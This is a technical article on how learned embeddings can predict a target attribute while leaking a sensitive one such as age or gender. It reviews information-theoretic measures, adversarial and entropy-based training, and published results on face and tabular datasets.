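# The trade-off between predicting a target attribute and leaking a sensitive attribute in learned embeddings

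## What does it mean for an embedding to predict one attribute and leak another?

An encoder is a function, now almost always a neural network, that turns an input such as a photograph, voice recording or sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the input's embedding or representation. A face recognition system, for example, can compare two people by comparing their short embeddings instead of the original pixels. But embeddings also tend to contain information that the task doesn't need. Researchers in algorithmic fairness and biometric privacy therefore try to build embeddings from which one attribute is easy to predict and another is not. This is difficult when the two attributes are correlated in the population, because information that helps predict one then also helps predict the other.

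X is the input and Z is its embedding. T is the target attribute, which Z should predict, and S is the sensitive attribute, which Z should not reveal. Utility is how much information Z carries about T, and leakage is how much it carries about S.

*Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) gives the example of a person who enrolls their face in an access control system. The system extracts a vector from the picture and stores it only to identify the person, so the target attribute T is identity. The same vector may also reveal the person's age, the sensitive attribute S, which the person never agreed to provide.

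In their set-up, a target predictor estimates T from Z. In adversarial training, a discriminator tries to predict S from Z while the encoder is still learning, and the encoder is penalised when the discriminator succeeds. The encoder's weights are then frozen, and a new model, the attacker, learns to predict S from the finished embeddings. Leakage is how well the attacker predicts S. The discriminator's failure to predict S is weaker evidence of low leakage, because the encoder was trained against that particular network.

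### How much comes through

Face recognition embeddings can leak age. In *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks*, Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on embeddings from two well-known face recognition encoders, ArcFace and AdaFace. The classifiers predicted which of four age groups a person belonged to with 88 to 95% accuracy, and gender with 95 to 98% accuracy. In one of the two photo collections, the Chicago Face Database, always guessing the largest age group would be right only about 30% of the time. The other collection is weaker evidence because it has about 72,000 pictures of just 80 celebrities, and a classifier trained on some pictures of a celebrity could get the age group right in others by identifying the person.

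*Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020), an older and broader survey, avoided that problem by using different people in the training and test sets. It tried to predict 113 attributes from face embeddings and succeeded for 74, with balanced accuracy above 90% at least on the half of the predictions in which the classifier was most confident. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy within each class, so chance is 50% for two classes.) Hairstyle, beards, glasses and age were among the easiest to predict, which is a bit surprising, since a good face recogniser ought to ignore them. The paper draws no conclusion about the other 39 attributes, because a classifier can miss a pattern that is there.

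General-purpose image encoders, not just face recognisers, can produce embeddings that carry information about age. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025) tests such encoders on faces of people aged 21 to 60. A linear model trained on the frozen embeddings ordered the faces by age with a mean rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. With untrained encoders, the figure was 0.20.

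Embeddings of inputs other than faces can also leak sensitive attributes. Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026), in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, audited 11 models that identify people by voice, eye movements, typing or gait. Their best classifiers recovered gender with accuracies of up to 94.8% from voice embeddings, 77.8% from gaze, 70.4% from gait and 69.1% from typing. They compare these figures with a 50% chance baseline, which can make the lower ones look stronger than they are. In the dataset behind the typing result, 60 of the 99 people with a gender label are men, so always guessing "man" would be right for about 61% of them. Two of the gait models, on one dataset, leaked essentially no information about gender.

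### Why deleting the column does not help

Deleting the column that holds S from a table before training does not prevent leakage when other columns correlate with S. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that Terhörst and colleagues used, most of the men have beards and few wear lipstick, earrings or make-up. An encoder that learns to represent beards will therefore also represent a good deal of information about gender, even if it was trained without the gender label.

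Weak correlations with S also add up. Suppose S is binary, each feature agrees with it only 60% of the time, and the features' errors are independent. An attacker who uses one feature guesses S with 60% accuracy, but a majority vote over 25 features is right about 85% of the time, and over 101 features about 98%. The errors of real features are not fully independent, so accuracy rises more slowly, but a photograph has many features for an attacker to combine.

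A photograph has no gender column to delete. ArcFace learns from identities and is not trained to predict gender. Even so, in *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that predicts gender from ArcFace embeddings with 95.8% balanced accuracy on people who were not in its training data.

### Privacy and fairness

People want to remove the sensitive attribute S from an embedding for two reasons. One is privacy, since somebody could steal or buy the stored vectors and learn S from them. The disclosure is itself a harm, whatever happens next, and the defence has to hold against any attacker, including ones that nobody has built yet.

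The fairness worry concerns decisions. A bank or an employer computes a prediction T̂ from Z, and the predictions come out differently for different groups. The usual formal demand in this literature is demographic parity, which requires predictions to be statistically independent of S. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups this means

P(T̂ = 1 | S = 0) = P(T̂ = 1 | S = 1).

If an employer invites 30% of the male applicants to an interview, the condition requires only that the employer also invite 30% of the female applicants. An employer who picks the men carefully and the women by lottery satisfies it, which is one reason some people prefer criteria that compare error rates between groups.

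The privacy requirement is stronger than demographic parity. If Z is independent of S, then any decision computed from Z alone is also independent of S and so satisfies demographic parity. The converse does not hold, because a predictor can satisfy demographic parity by not using the information about S that Z contains. Anyone who obtained a single embedding could still read S from it.

### A two-bit example, and how to count

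Researchers use information theory to measure how much of S is in Z. A small example introduces the measures, and later sections use it again. In this example, S and T are bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 0.5, and they agree with probability 0.8. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) therefore have probability 0.4 each, and (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 0.1 each. The encoder sees both bits, so its input is X = (S, T).

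The base rate of a group is the share of its members with T = 1. Here it is 80% in the group S = 1 and 20% in the group S = 0. A perfect predictor of T would therefore predict T = 1 for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, which is far from demographic parity.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable with probabilities p(s) it is H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), in bits, and a fair bit has an entropy of exactly 1. For a bit that equals 1 with probability p, the formula becomes the binary entropy function h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). (Papers that use natural logarithms get nats instead of bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

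Conditional entropy, H(S|T), is the average uncertainty about S that remains for someone who knows T. In the example, S differs from T with probability 0.2 whatever T is, so H(S|T) = h(0.2) = 0.722 bits.

Cross-entropy scores a forecaster whose probabilities may be wrong. It is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the forecaster assigned to the true value of S. For example, an overconfident attacker who sees T and always assigns 90% to S = T, when the correct probability is 80%, has a cross-entropy of −0.8 log₂ 0.9 − 0.2 log₂ 0.1 = 0.786 bits.

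The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much that mistake adds to the attacker's loss. Between a true distribution p and a forecast q, it is D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. Here it is 0.064 bits, the attacker's loss of 0.786 minus the unavoidable 0.722.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning the other:

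I(S;T) = H(S) − H(S|T) = 1 − h(0.2) = 0.278 bits.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare also give mutual information as H(S) + H(T) − H(S,T), which here is 1 + 1 − 1.722, and as the KL divergence between the joint distribution of S and T and the distribution they would have if they were independent. The second form shows why mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent, so I(S;T̂) = 0 is another way to write demographic parity.

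Conditional mutual information, I(S;Z|T) = H(S|T) − H(S|Z,T), measures how much Z reveals about S to someone who already knows T. It equals H(S|T), here 0.722 bits, if Z copies both S and T, and zero if Z copies only T.

Öztürk and colleagues prove that H(S) minus the cross-entropy of any attacker is a lower bound on I(S;Z). If Z = T, the overconfident attacker above gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.786 = 0.214 bits of leakage, which is below the true 0.278 bits by exactly the KL divergence. An attacker that does better than chance is therefore proof of leakage, but a failed attack doesn't rule leakage out, since a stronger attacker might succeed.

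### What later processing can and cannot do

An encoder that works from the input alone gives a chain, S → X → Z. The arrows mean that Z depends on S only through X: for someone who knows X, learning S adds nothing about Z. Every chain of this kind, which probabilists call a Markov chain, obeys the data-processing inequality,

I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;X).

To prove that I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;X), we split the information that X and Z jointly carry about S in both possible orders: I(S;X) + I(S;Z|X) = I(S;Z) + I(S;X|Z). I(S;Z|X) is zero because S → X → Z is a Markov chain, and I(S;X|Z) cannot be negative.

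By the same argument, if someone computes Z′ from Z, then I(S;Z′) ≤ I(S;Z), so no later processing of Z can add information about S. This makes the embedding a sensible place to put the defence. If the system deletes the photograph and keeps a Z that carries 0.1 bits about age, no program that has only Z can extract 0.2 bits. The inequality also applies to the target, which is a drawback because later processing of Z cannot recover information about T that the encoder discarded.

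*Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation models, relies on this principle but reverses the access control case, with age as the target and identity as the sensitive attribute. It tests whether such a model's internal features identify people by averaging the features over the image and comparing pairs of faces. The paper notes that averaging "preserves identity information if present but cannot create it". A second test attaches a more elaborate pooling module to the frozen features and trains it for face recognition on a large face dataset. The trained module adds general knowledge about faces, but any information it extracts about the particular face in a test picture must have come through the frozen features. Processing can therefore make S much easier to read without adding information about S.

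The inequality accounts for how much information an embedding contains, but not for how hard that information is to extract. Encryption shows how large the difference can be. When Kaushik and colleagues encrypted their embeddings, classifiers trained on the ciphertext guessed gender correctly about half the time, no better than chance. Yet the amount of information had hardly changed. With a public-key scheme like theirs, the ciphertext and the public key together still determine the embedding, up to some rounding, although an attacker has no feasible way to compute it.

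I(S;Z) also doesn't account for side information, so a value of zero is guaranteed to protect S only against attackers who have no information about the person besides Z. Suppose the encoder in the two-bit example outputs only whether S and T agree. That output has the same distribution in both groups, so I(S;Z) = 0 and the embedding looks safe. But an attacker who knows T from another source can combine it with Z to recover S exactly, and I(S;Z|T) is 0.722 bits.

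### Where the conflict comes from

Here are the simplest embeddings available in the two-bit example.

| Embedding Z | Utility I(T;Z) | Leakage I(S;Z) | Attacker's accuracy on S |
|---|---|---|---|
| a constant | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| T | 1 bit | 0.278 bits | 80% |
| S | 0.278 bits | 1 bit | 100% |
| (S, T) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |

Copying T is better than copying both bits, but it still leaks 0.278 bits, enough for an attacker who guesses that S equals Z to be right 80% of the time (last column). No encoder can keep the full bit of utility and leak less. If T can be computed from Z, then by the data processing inequality Z must carry at least as much information about S as T does. In general, predicting T perfectly requires leaking at least I(S;T).

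If the sensitive attribute S and the target attribute T are independent, the embedding Z = T predicts T perfectly and leaks nothing about S. Roy and Boddeti give age and gender as an example of a pair for which both goals can reach their optimum, and beard and gender as a pair for which they cannot.

If the input determines T, an embedding can predict T without leaking an independent S. Otherwise, hiding S may remove information about T. Let S and T be independent fair bits, and suppose that pictures of the group S = 0 show T clearly while pictures of the group S = 1 are too dark to show anything. The pictures carry half a bit about T on average, but their darkness reveals the group. To hide S, the encoder has to output T for each clear picture and a coin flip for each dark one. The resulting bit matches T 75% of the time and carries only 0.189 bits about it. Accuracy doesn't fall, since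 75% was also the best possible from the original pictures, but it is no longer possible to tell which predictions are guesses.

Face recognition is the opposite extreme from independence. Öztürk and colleagues point out that if each person has one gender label, gender is a function of identity. An embedding that identifies a person therefore also determines their gender, and the leakage is all of H(S). An attacker who holds a labelled embedding of the same person can match the two vectors without using a classifier, so removal can only protect people whom the attacker has not already labelled. A person's age varies between photographs, so an encoder could in principle recognise someone without encoding how old they look. But their date of birth never changes, and an access control system usually records the day each user enrolled, so an attacker who identifies the person and knows both dates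 can calculate their age at enrolment.

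## How are the two goals written as likelihoods and KL divergences?

Adversarial training is the usual way to make an encoder keep T and hide S. It is a game between three networks: the encoder, the target predictor and the discriminator. The target predictor outputs q_T(t|z), its probability for each value of T, and the discriminator outputs q_D(s|z), its probability for each value of S. Both learn to give the true label a high probability.

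*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) gave an early version of this objective, in which the encoder minimises a weighted sum of three terms: the error in rebuilding X from Z, the error in predicting T, and the discriminator's average log-likelihood for S, which is high when the discriminator predicts S well. If the loss had only the last term, the encoder could minimise it by giving every input the same embedding.

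They also connect the discriminator to fairness. A yes-or-no decision computed from Z can double as a guess about S, so the gap in the rate of positive decisions between two groups can't exceed the gap the best discriminator achieves, provided the discriminator could have learned the same decision rule. They tested the method on hospital records and on Adult, a set of 45,222 census records used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. At most of the settings they tried, it gave better combinations of accuracy and demographic parity than an earlier clustering method.

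Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, dropped the rebuilding term and analysed the game that remains. Feutry, Piantanida and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks*, used the same three networks to hide people's identities. In the notation of Roy and Boddeti, the game is

min over E and q_T, max over q_D, of KL(p(t|x)‖q_T(t|z)) − α KL(p(s|x)‖q_D(s|z)),

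averaged over the training inputs. Here E is the encoder, p(t|x) and p(s|x) are the true label distributions, and α is the trade-off parameter, which sets how much hiding S counts relative to predicting T.

Unlike the encoder in the previous section, Xie and colleagues' encoder receives S as well as X. They reason that a network given a label that marks a picture as dark can learn to brighten it. But S then reaches Z directly, so I(S;X) is no longer an upper bound on leakage, and users of the encoder must know S for every new input.

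### From KL divergence to log-likelihood

The KL terms look more complicated than they are. A training label is normally one-hot, meaning that p(s|x) is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. All but one of the terms in the sum Σ p log(p/q) then vanish, which leaves

KL(p(s|x)‖q_D(s|z)) = 1 · log(1/q_D(s|z)) = −log q_D(s|z),

with s now the recorded class. This is the discriminator's negative log-likelihood. If it gives the true class 80%, the KL divergence is 0.322 bits. The same holds for T. If the input leaves some doubt about S, the average KL divergence equals the average negative log-likelihood minus H(S|X), which no network can change, so the gradients are the same.

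### What the encoder minimises against the best discriminator

Suppose we freeze the encoder and train the discriminator as well as possible. Adding and subtracting log p(s|z) splits its average loss into two parts:

E[−log q_D(S|Z)] = H(S|Z) + E[KL(p(s|Z)‖q_D(s|Z))].

The discriminator does not affect H(S|Z), and the KL term is zero exactly when q_D(s|z) = p(s|z). So the best discriminator outputs the true probability of each class given the embedding, and its loss is H(S|Z). Xie and colleagues, and later Roy and Boddeti, prove this result with Lagrange multipliers.

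The same argument applies to the target predictor. Against the best versions of both networks, the encoder therefore minimises

H(T|Z) − α H(S|Z) = −I(T;Z) + α I(S;Z) + constant,

because H(T) and H(S) don't depend on the encoder. This is the link between the game and information theory: the encoder maximises utility minus α times leakage, and the discriminator is a device for estimating the leakage.

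In the two-bit example, where S and T agree 80% of the time, the loss with α = 1 is 0 bits for a constant embedding or one that copies both bits, −0.722 bits for Z = T and 0.722 bits for Z = S. Z = T has the lowest loss of the four and is also the sensible choice.

In practice the discriminator is never optimal, so the encoder can lower its own loss in two ways. It can remove information about S, which raises H(S|Z), or it can make the discriminator's predictions worse, which raises the KL term without removing any information. Suppose S is a fair bit, Z = S, and the discriminator assigns 99% probability to S = Z. If the encoder switches to Z = 1 − S, the discriminator assigns only 1% to the true class, and its loss rises to 6.64 bits. Z still leaks the full bit, and a retrained discriminator would recover S exactly. *Migrate Demographic Group For Fair GNNs* (2023), which studies graph neural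 networks, gives this leakage through "flipped" attributes as a reason to change the plain cross-entropy loss.

A discriminator's loss, like an attacker's, gives only a lower bound on I(S;Z), and pushing down a lower bound need not push down the quantity itself. (Some of the penalties that work without a discriminator bound the leakage from above instead.)

### Replacing the likelihood with entropy

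Roy and Boddeti's 2019 remedy changes what the encoder aims for. The discriminator still learns to predict S, but the encoder now minimises

KL(p(t|x)‖q_T(t|z)) + α KL(q_D(s|z)‖U),

where U is the uniform distribution over the m classes of S. Writing out the second divergence gives log m − H(q_D), so the encoder maximises the entropy of the discriminator's prediction. They call this maximum-entropy training. It has a practical advantage in that the encoder's own loss no longer contains the label of S. The discriminator needs labelled examples, but the encoder can also learn from examples without them.

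An example with a three-class sensitive attribute shows why an entropy loss can limit leakage better than a likelihood loss. The discriminator predicts (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) for one input and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) for another, and the first class is correct for both. The likelihood loss is the same for both predictions because each gives the correct class a probability of 0.33. But the entropy is 1.46 bits for the first prediction and 1.58 bits for the second, the maximum for three classes. The entropy loss therefore favors the second prediction, which is the only one of the two that gives an attacker no information about the sensitive attribute.

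The argument is weaker than it looks, because it considers a single person. If the discriminator is the best possible, its probabilities are correct, so among all the people who receive the prediction (0.33, 0.17, 0.5), 33% belong to the first class, 17% to the second and 50% to the third. Their average log-likelihood is

0.33 log₂ 0.33 + 0.17 log₂ 0.17 + 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = −1.46 bits,

which is minus the entropy. For the uniform prediction the average is −1.58 bits. The likelihood loss therefore does prefer the uniform prediction once we average over people, and by exactly as much as the entropy loss does.

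In general, when the discriminator is optimal, q_D = p(s|z), the sensitive term is E[log p(S|Z)] = −H(S|Z) in the likelihood version and log m − H(S|Z) in the entropy version. These differ only by the constant log m, so the two versions have the same optimal encoders. Any advantage of one over the other must come from a discriminator that is not optimal or from the encoder's update steps.

### Which gradient is right?

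The gradient for each encoder update is computed with the discriminator held fixed. If the discriminator is the best one for the current encoder, changing the encoder affects the sensitive term both directly and indirectly, by changing which discriminator is best. This gradient leaves out the indirect effect.

In the likelihood version, the discriminator has maximised the same log-likelihood that the encoder is reducing, so a small change in the discriminator has no first-order effect. By the envelope theorem, the frozen gradient is then exactly the gradient of −H(S|Z), and hence of I(S;Z). The theorem doesn't apply to the entropy version, because the discriminator has not optimised its own entropy. The indirect effect through the discriminator is generally not zero there, so the frozen gradient is generally not the gradient of the leakage.

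In the two-bit example, the real leakage can fall while the entropy loss stays the same. When Z = T, the best discriminator assigns 80% probability to S = Z. If the encoder then changes Z from 1 to 0 for a small share ε of the population, all with S = 1, the probability assigned to their true class falls from 80% to 20%, so the average log-likelihood falls by 2ε bits. To first order, the real leakage falls by the same amount. But the discriminator's entropy is 0.722 bits at both Z = 0 and Z = 1, so the entropy loss doesn't reward the encoder for this change.

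Real embeddings vary continuously, so the entropy gradient is seldom exactly zero. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes an example, measured as the derivative of the loss, in nats, with respect to the discriminator's log-odds for the true class. S has two classes, and the left column gives the probability the discriminator assigns to the true one. A positive derivative means that minimizing the loss makes the true class look less likely, and a negative derivative means the opposite.

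| Probability of the true class | Likelihood loss | Entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| 1% | 0.99 | −0.05 |

The likelihood loss gives the encoder its largest gradients on examples that already fool the discriminator, and very small ones on examples that the discriminator confidently gets right. Edwards and Storkey ran into these weak gradients when the discriminator was too good, and found that the gradients were uninformative when it was too poor. They tried pausing the discriminator's training when its accuracy rose above about 90% and the encoder's training when that accuracy fell below about 60%, which sometimes helped. *Shielded Representations* (2023) also drops cross-entropy, arguing that its gradients are poorly suited to removing information. The entropy loss pulls every example towards the point where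 the discriminator is undecided and stops there.

The likelihood gradient is correct if the discriminator keeps up with the encoder, but it can go badly wrong otherwise. The entropy gradient is slightly wrong even in the ideal case, but it is much less likely to overshoot.

### When the classes of S are unequal

A uniform target makes sense when every class of S is equally common, but about 67% of the people in the Adult dataset are men. If an embedding reveals nothing about gender, the best discriminator predicts "man" with 67% probability for everyone, and this prediction has an entropy of about 0.91 bits. No encoder can raise the average entropy to 1 bit, the entropy of a uniform prediction, because the average of p(s|z) over all embeddings is always p(s).

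The entropy loss is harmless when the discriminator is optimal. The average KL divergence from uniform then equals I(S;Z) + log m − H(S), so it is smallest when the leakage I(S;Z) is zero, although the divergence stays above zero. But when the discriminator is frozen, the loss rewards the encoder for moving people to embeddings where the discriminator outputs 50–50. Women are more common at those embeddings than in the population, so the embeddings leak information about the sensitive attribute. This incentive disappears only after the discriminator relearns the probabilities there.

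This also limits a result of Roy and Boddeti, who prove that if S and T are independent, the best encoder makes the discriminator's output uniform. Their proof assumes that the encoder can set the discriminator's probabilities freely. But an optimal discriminator can give a uniform output for every input only if the classes are equally common. A natural correction is to replace the uniform distribution U with the class frequencies p(s), because the average of KL(q_D(s|Z)‖p(s)) is exactly I(S;Z) when the discriminator is optimal.

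### Why the likelihood game goes round in circles

A model with two numbers, g and w, is enough to show the cycling. Let S be a fair bit, and let the encoder place the S = 1 group at z = g/2 and the S = 0 group at z = −g/2, a gap of g. The discriminator's log-odds for S = 1 are wz. When g and w are small, its average log-likelihood is approximately −log 2 + wg/4 nats.

The discriminator climbs this function, so w changes at the rate g/4. The encoder descends it (with α = 1), so g changes at the rate −w/4. Therefore w² + g² stays constant, and the point (w, g) moves around a circle. When the gap g reaches zero, nothing leaks, but w is still positive, so the encoder keeps decreasing g and the groups swap sides. The discriminator then has to learn the opposite rule, and the cycle repeats. If both networks instead update simultaneously with a finite step size η, each update multiplies w² + g²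 by 1 + η²/16, and the path spirals outwards.

Under the entropy loss, the gap g instead changes at the rate −w²g/16. Because this rate is proportional to g, the gap shrinks to zero without changing sign, while w settles at a constant.

Roy and Boddeti found a similar contrast in a game where the encoder, discriminator and target predictor each have one weight. With the predictor's weight held at zero, the likelihood version circled the stationary point without converging, while the entropy version converged. The example can't be used to compare leakage, because the input is always 1, so every person gets the same embedding and it can't reveal the sensitive attribute. The cycling depends on the form of the discriminator, since both versions converged when Roy and Boddeti made it quadratic in z.

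Another remedy keeps the likelihood game's structure but keeps the discriminator up to date with the encoder. Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2021), in *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, replace the discriminator and target predictor with kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear method that minimises squared error and has an exact formula for its best solution. For each batch, they compute that solution and pass the encoder's gradient through the formula, which turns the game into an ordinary minimisation. They prove that an encoder trained against approximate solutions can't do better on both goals at once than one trained against exact solutions, when both encoders are evaluated with the best kernel ridge regression predictors.

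On German credit, a set of 1,000 bank customers in which T is creditworthiness and S is age, the attacker's accuracy averaged 87.1% over five runs of the ordinary likelihood game with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Accuracy on the raw data was 87.0%, so the typical run had removed nothing. With the exact solver, accuracy was 80.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, close to the roughly 81% that a constant guess scores. On face photographs where T was high cheekbones and S was the correlated attribute of smiling, the likelihood game covered only a small part of the trade-off curve and varied a lot between runs.

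An exact solution is optimal only within its family of models, and a stronger attacker might still recover the sensitive attribute. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) stabilises adversarial training by damping the interaction between the networks, and also warns that embeddings trained against a weak adversary may leak to a stronger one.

### The 2019 results

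Roy and Boddeti compared the entropy and likelihood losses on several datasets. In a small synthetic test with four clouds of points, the attacker recovered the sensitive attribute with 63% accuracy after entropy training and 70% after likelihood training. Both used α = 0.1, though the same α may not set the same strength of removal under different losses.

Roy and Boddeti's most striking result was on German credit, where target accuracy was 86.3% and the attacker's was 72.7% after entropy training, compared with 74.4% and 80.2% for the likelihood game. It's hard to give this result any weight, because a later paper from the same laboratory, *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti, 2019), lists entropy training at 72.5% and 80.0%, which is no better than the likelihood game. For the raw data, Roy and Boddeti give 87% for credit and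 80% for the sensitive attribute, but the later paper has those numbers the other way round. The sensitive attribute is also gender in Roy and Boddeti's paper but age in the later one.

On Adult, with gender as S, the differences are small. Target accuracy was 84.6% with entropy training and 84.4% with likelihood training, and the attacker's accuracy was 65.5% and 67.7%, respectively. Always guessing "man" scores about 67% without using the embedding, so neither attacker did meaningfully better than that baseline. The 65.5% result is below it, which suggests a poor attacker rather than better protection from entropy training.

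The Extended Yale B experiment is more convincing. It uses photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, with identity as T and the direction of the light as S. The attacker predicted the lighting direction with 40% accuracy after entropy training and 57% after likelihood training, while identity accuracy was 89% for both. On the raw images, accuracy was 96% for lighting and 78% for identity, so hiding the lighting direction improved recognition. With only 190 training images, a network that ignores lighting probably has less to overfit.

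An attacker guessing at random would be right 20% of the time, so even the better embedding leaked a good deal about lighting. Lighting is independent of identity, so predicting identity should not require that leak. Sadeghi and colleagues (2019) reduced the attacker's accuracy to 20%, with identity accuracy at 86%, by solving for the encoder exactly instead of training it by gradient steps. The leak that remained after entropy training therefore seems to come from the optimisation or the choice of networks, not from a conflict between the goals.

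The trade-off curves come from two collections of small photographs. In CIFAR-100, S is an image's class, one of 100, and T is its superclass, one of 20 groups of five classes each. An attacker who knows the superclass can guess one of its five classes at random and be right 20% of the time, so the ideal that Roy and Boddeti describe, 100% target accuracy with 1% attacker accuracy, is impossible. More generally, if the target predictor's accuracy is a, an attacker who guesses within the predicted superclass has accuracy a/5. The last column of the table gives a/5 for a selection of their results.

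| Training | Target accuracy | Attacker's accuracy | Guess within predicted superclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 72.0% | 30.7% | 14.4% |
| Likelihood | 71.3% | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| Likelihood | 69.4% | 14.4% | 13.9% |
| Entropy | 71.2% | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Entropy | 67.6% | 13.2% | 13.5% |
| Entropy | 60.0% | 3.8% | 12.0% |

Roy and Boddeti conclude that entropy training gives far better trade-offs than likelihood training. Entropy training did produce embeddings with target accuracies between 25% and 69%, a range that no likelihood run reached. But for all of these embeddings, the trained attacker scored lower than it could have by guessing a class within the predicted superclass. An attacker can identify the class at least 12% of the time from the embedding with 60.0% target accuracy, even though the trained attacker did worse. At target accuracies of about 70% and above, where the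 trained attackers did beat such guessing, the likelihood version leaked slightly less.

The same thing happened on CIFAR-10, where T is whether the pictured object is living and S is which of ten classes it belongs to. Entropy training reached 92.3% target accuracy, and the attacker identified the class with 12.0% accuracy. But guessing a class at random from the predicted group, living or non-living, would have been right at least 18% of the time.

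Of these real datasets, only Yale B gives decent evidence for the entropy loss, and it is a small dataset.

### Focal entropy

Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, raise a different objection to maximum entropy, which is that a uniform prediction treats all confusions alike when S has thousands of classes, such as the identities in a face collection. Confusing a person with someone who looks similar is much harder to undo than confusing them with someone who looks completely different. They also report that ordinary entropy training can end in label swapping, where the discriminator mistakes each person for one particular other person. An attacker can reverse a one-to-one swap, so the embedding still contains the identity information.

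For each input, the focal entropy loss splits the classes of S into the k classes most similar to the input and the remaining classes. Similarity comes from the labels or from a model's scores. The encoder learns to make the discriminator's prediction uniform within each group instead of over all the classes. Since the similar group is small, confusion among its members has more weight.

The paper isn't consistent about how much more probability the similar classes get. The text divides the probability equally between the two groups, but with 100 classes and k = 5, the formula gives the five similar classes 95% of it, or 19% each. The version recommended for training doesn't need to set this split, because it computes a separate divergence from uniform for each group.

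The architecture also changes so that the encoder produces a target part and a residual part. One pair of predictors learns the target attribute T from the target part and the sensitive attribute S from the residual part, which encourages the encoder to put the sensitive information in the residual part. An opposing pair is trained to predict S from the target part and T from the residual part, and the encoder is trained to make their predictions worse. After training, the user discards the residual part.

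On CIFAR-100 with k = 5, focal entropy gave 82% target accuracy and 16% attacker accuracy. Ordinary entropy in the same system gave 70% target accuracy and the same attacker accuracy. This is the paper's most informative comparison because only the loss changes. At 82% target accuracy, guessing at random within the predicted superclass would be right 16.4% of the time, so the attacker learned essentially nothing beyond the superclass.

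There is a simple possible explanation for the 12-point gain. An image's class determines its superclass, so

I(S;Z) = I(T;Z) + I(S;Z|T).

Penalising all the leakage therefore also penalises the utility. But each superclass has exactly five classes, so the five similar classes may be those of the image's own superclass. If they are, and each group's probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, focal entropy lets the encoder reveal the superclass and penalises only the information Z carries about the class beyond that. Penalising this conditional leakage, I(S;Z|T), doesn't conflict with predicting T. On this reading, the gain comes mainly from requiring the encoder to remove less information about S, and it should be largest where S determines T.

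Accuracy on CIFAR-100 also changed fairly smoothly during training with focal entropy, but oscillated repeatedly with ordinary entropy. Convergence in the 2019 linear game evidently didn't carry over to a large network with 100 sensitive classes.

The comparisons with other methods are less reliable. Klein and Nabi list 74% target accuracy and 80% attacker accuracy for the likelihood game on CIFAR-100, while Roy and Boddeti had about 71% and 15%. Klein and Nabi's German credit results also include the 74% and 80% pair, so this may be a copying error. They also list 57% attacker accuracy for entropy training on Yale B, while the 2019 figure was 40%.

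On German credit, Adult and Yale B, k is set to the total number of classes, so focal entropy reduces to ordinary entropy. The good results on these datasets, such as 90% identity accuracy on Yale B with attacker accuracy of 20%, must therefore come from something else, perhaps the split embedding. On Adult, the attacker scored 62%, again below the 67% from always guessing "man".

The hardest test used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, with facial attributes as T and identity as S. Without an adversarial penalty, an attacker identified the person 75% of the time. Ordinary entropy reduced this to 6.1% and focal entropy, with k = 16, to 0.7%, both at 90% target accuracy. An attacker with about twice the discriminator's capacity reached 0.9%. With 10,177 identities, a random guess is right about 0.01% of the time, so even with the best of these embeddings, the attacker identified people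 about 70 times as often as chance.

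## How can leakage be penalised without a discriminator?

A discriminator only bounds I(S;Z) from below, so an upper bound would make a more useful penalty. If training brought an upper bound down to 0.1 bits, no attacker could extract more than 0.1 bits about S from Z.

In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) derived an upper bound that needs no discriminator. Their encoder maps each input x to a distribution q(z|x), usually a Gaussian whose mean comes from a neural network, and samples the embedding from it.

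### Deriving the bound

The chain rule splits the information that Z carries about S and X together in two ways:

I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S) = I(X;Z) + I(S;Z|X).

The encoder sees only X, so I(S;Z|X) = 0 and

I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S).

Leakage is the information the embedding Z carries about the input, minus the information Z carries about the input given the sensitive attribute S. An upper bound on leakage requires an upper bound on the first term and a lower bound on the second.

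The first term is the average KL divergence between q(z|x) and q(z), the distribution of embeddings over the whole population. Since q(z) is hard to compute, we replace it with a simple distribution r(z), such as a standard Gaussian. This adds KL(q(z)‖r(z)), which can't be negative, so

I(X;Z) ≤ E KL(q(z|x)‖r(z)).

For the second term, we train a decoder p(x|z,s) to rebuild the input from the embedding and S. By definition I(X;Z|S) = H(X|S) − H(X|Z,S), and the decoder's average negative log-likelihood is at least H(X|Z,S), just as a discriminator's is at least H(S|Z). So

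I(X;Z|S) ≥ H(X|S) + E log p(x|z,s).

Subtracting gives the result:

I(S;Z) ≤ E KL(q(z|x)‖r(z)) − E log p(x|z,s) − H(X|S).

H(X|S) depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. What remains is a compression term and a reconstruction term.

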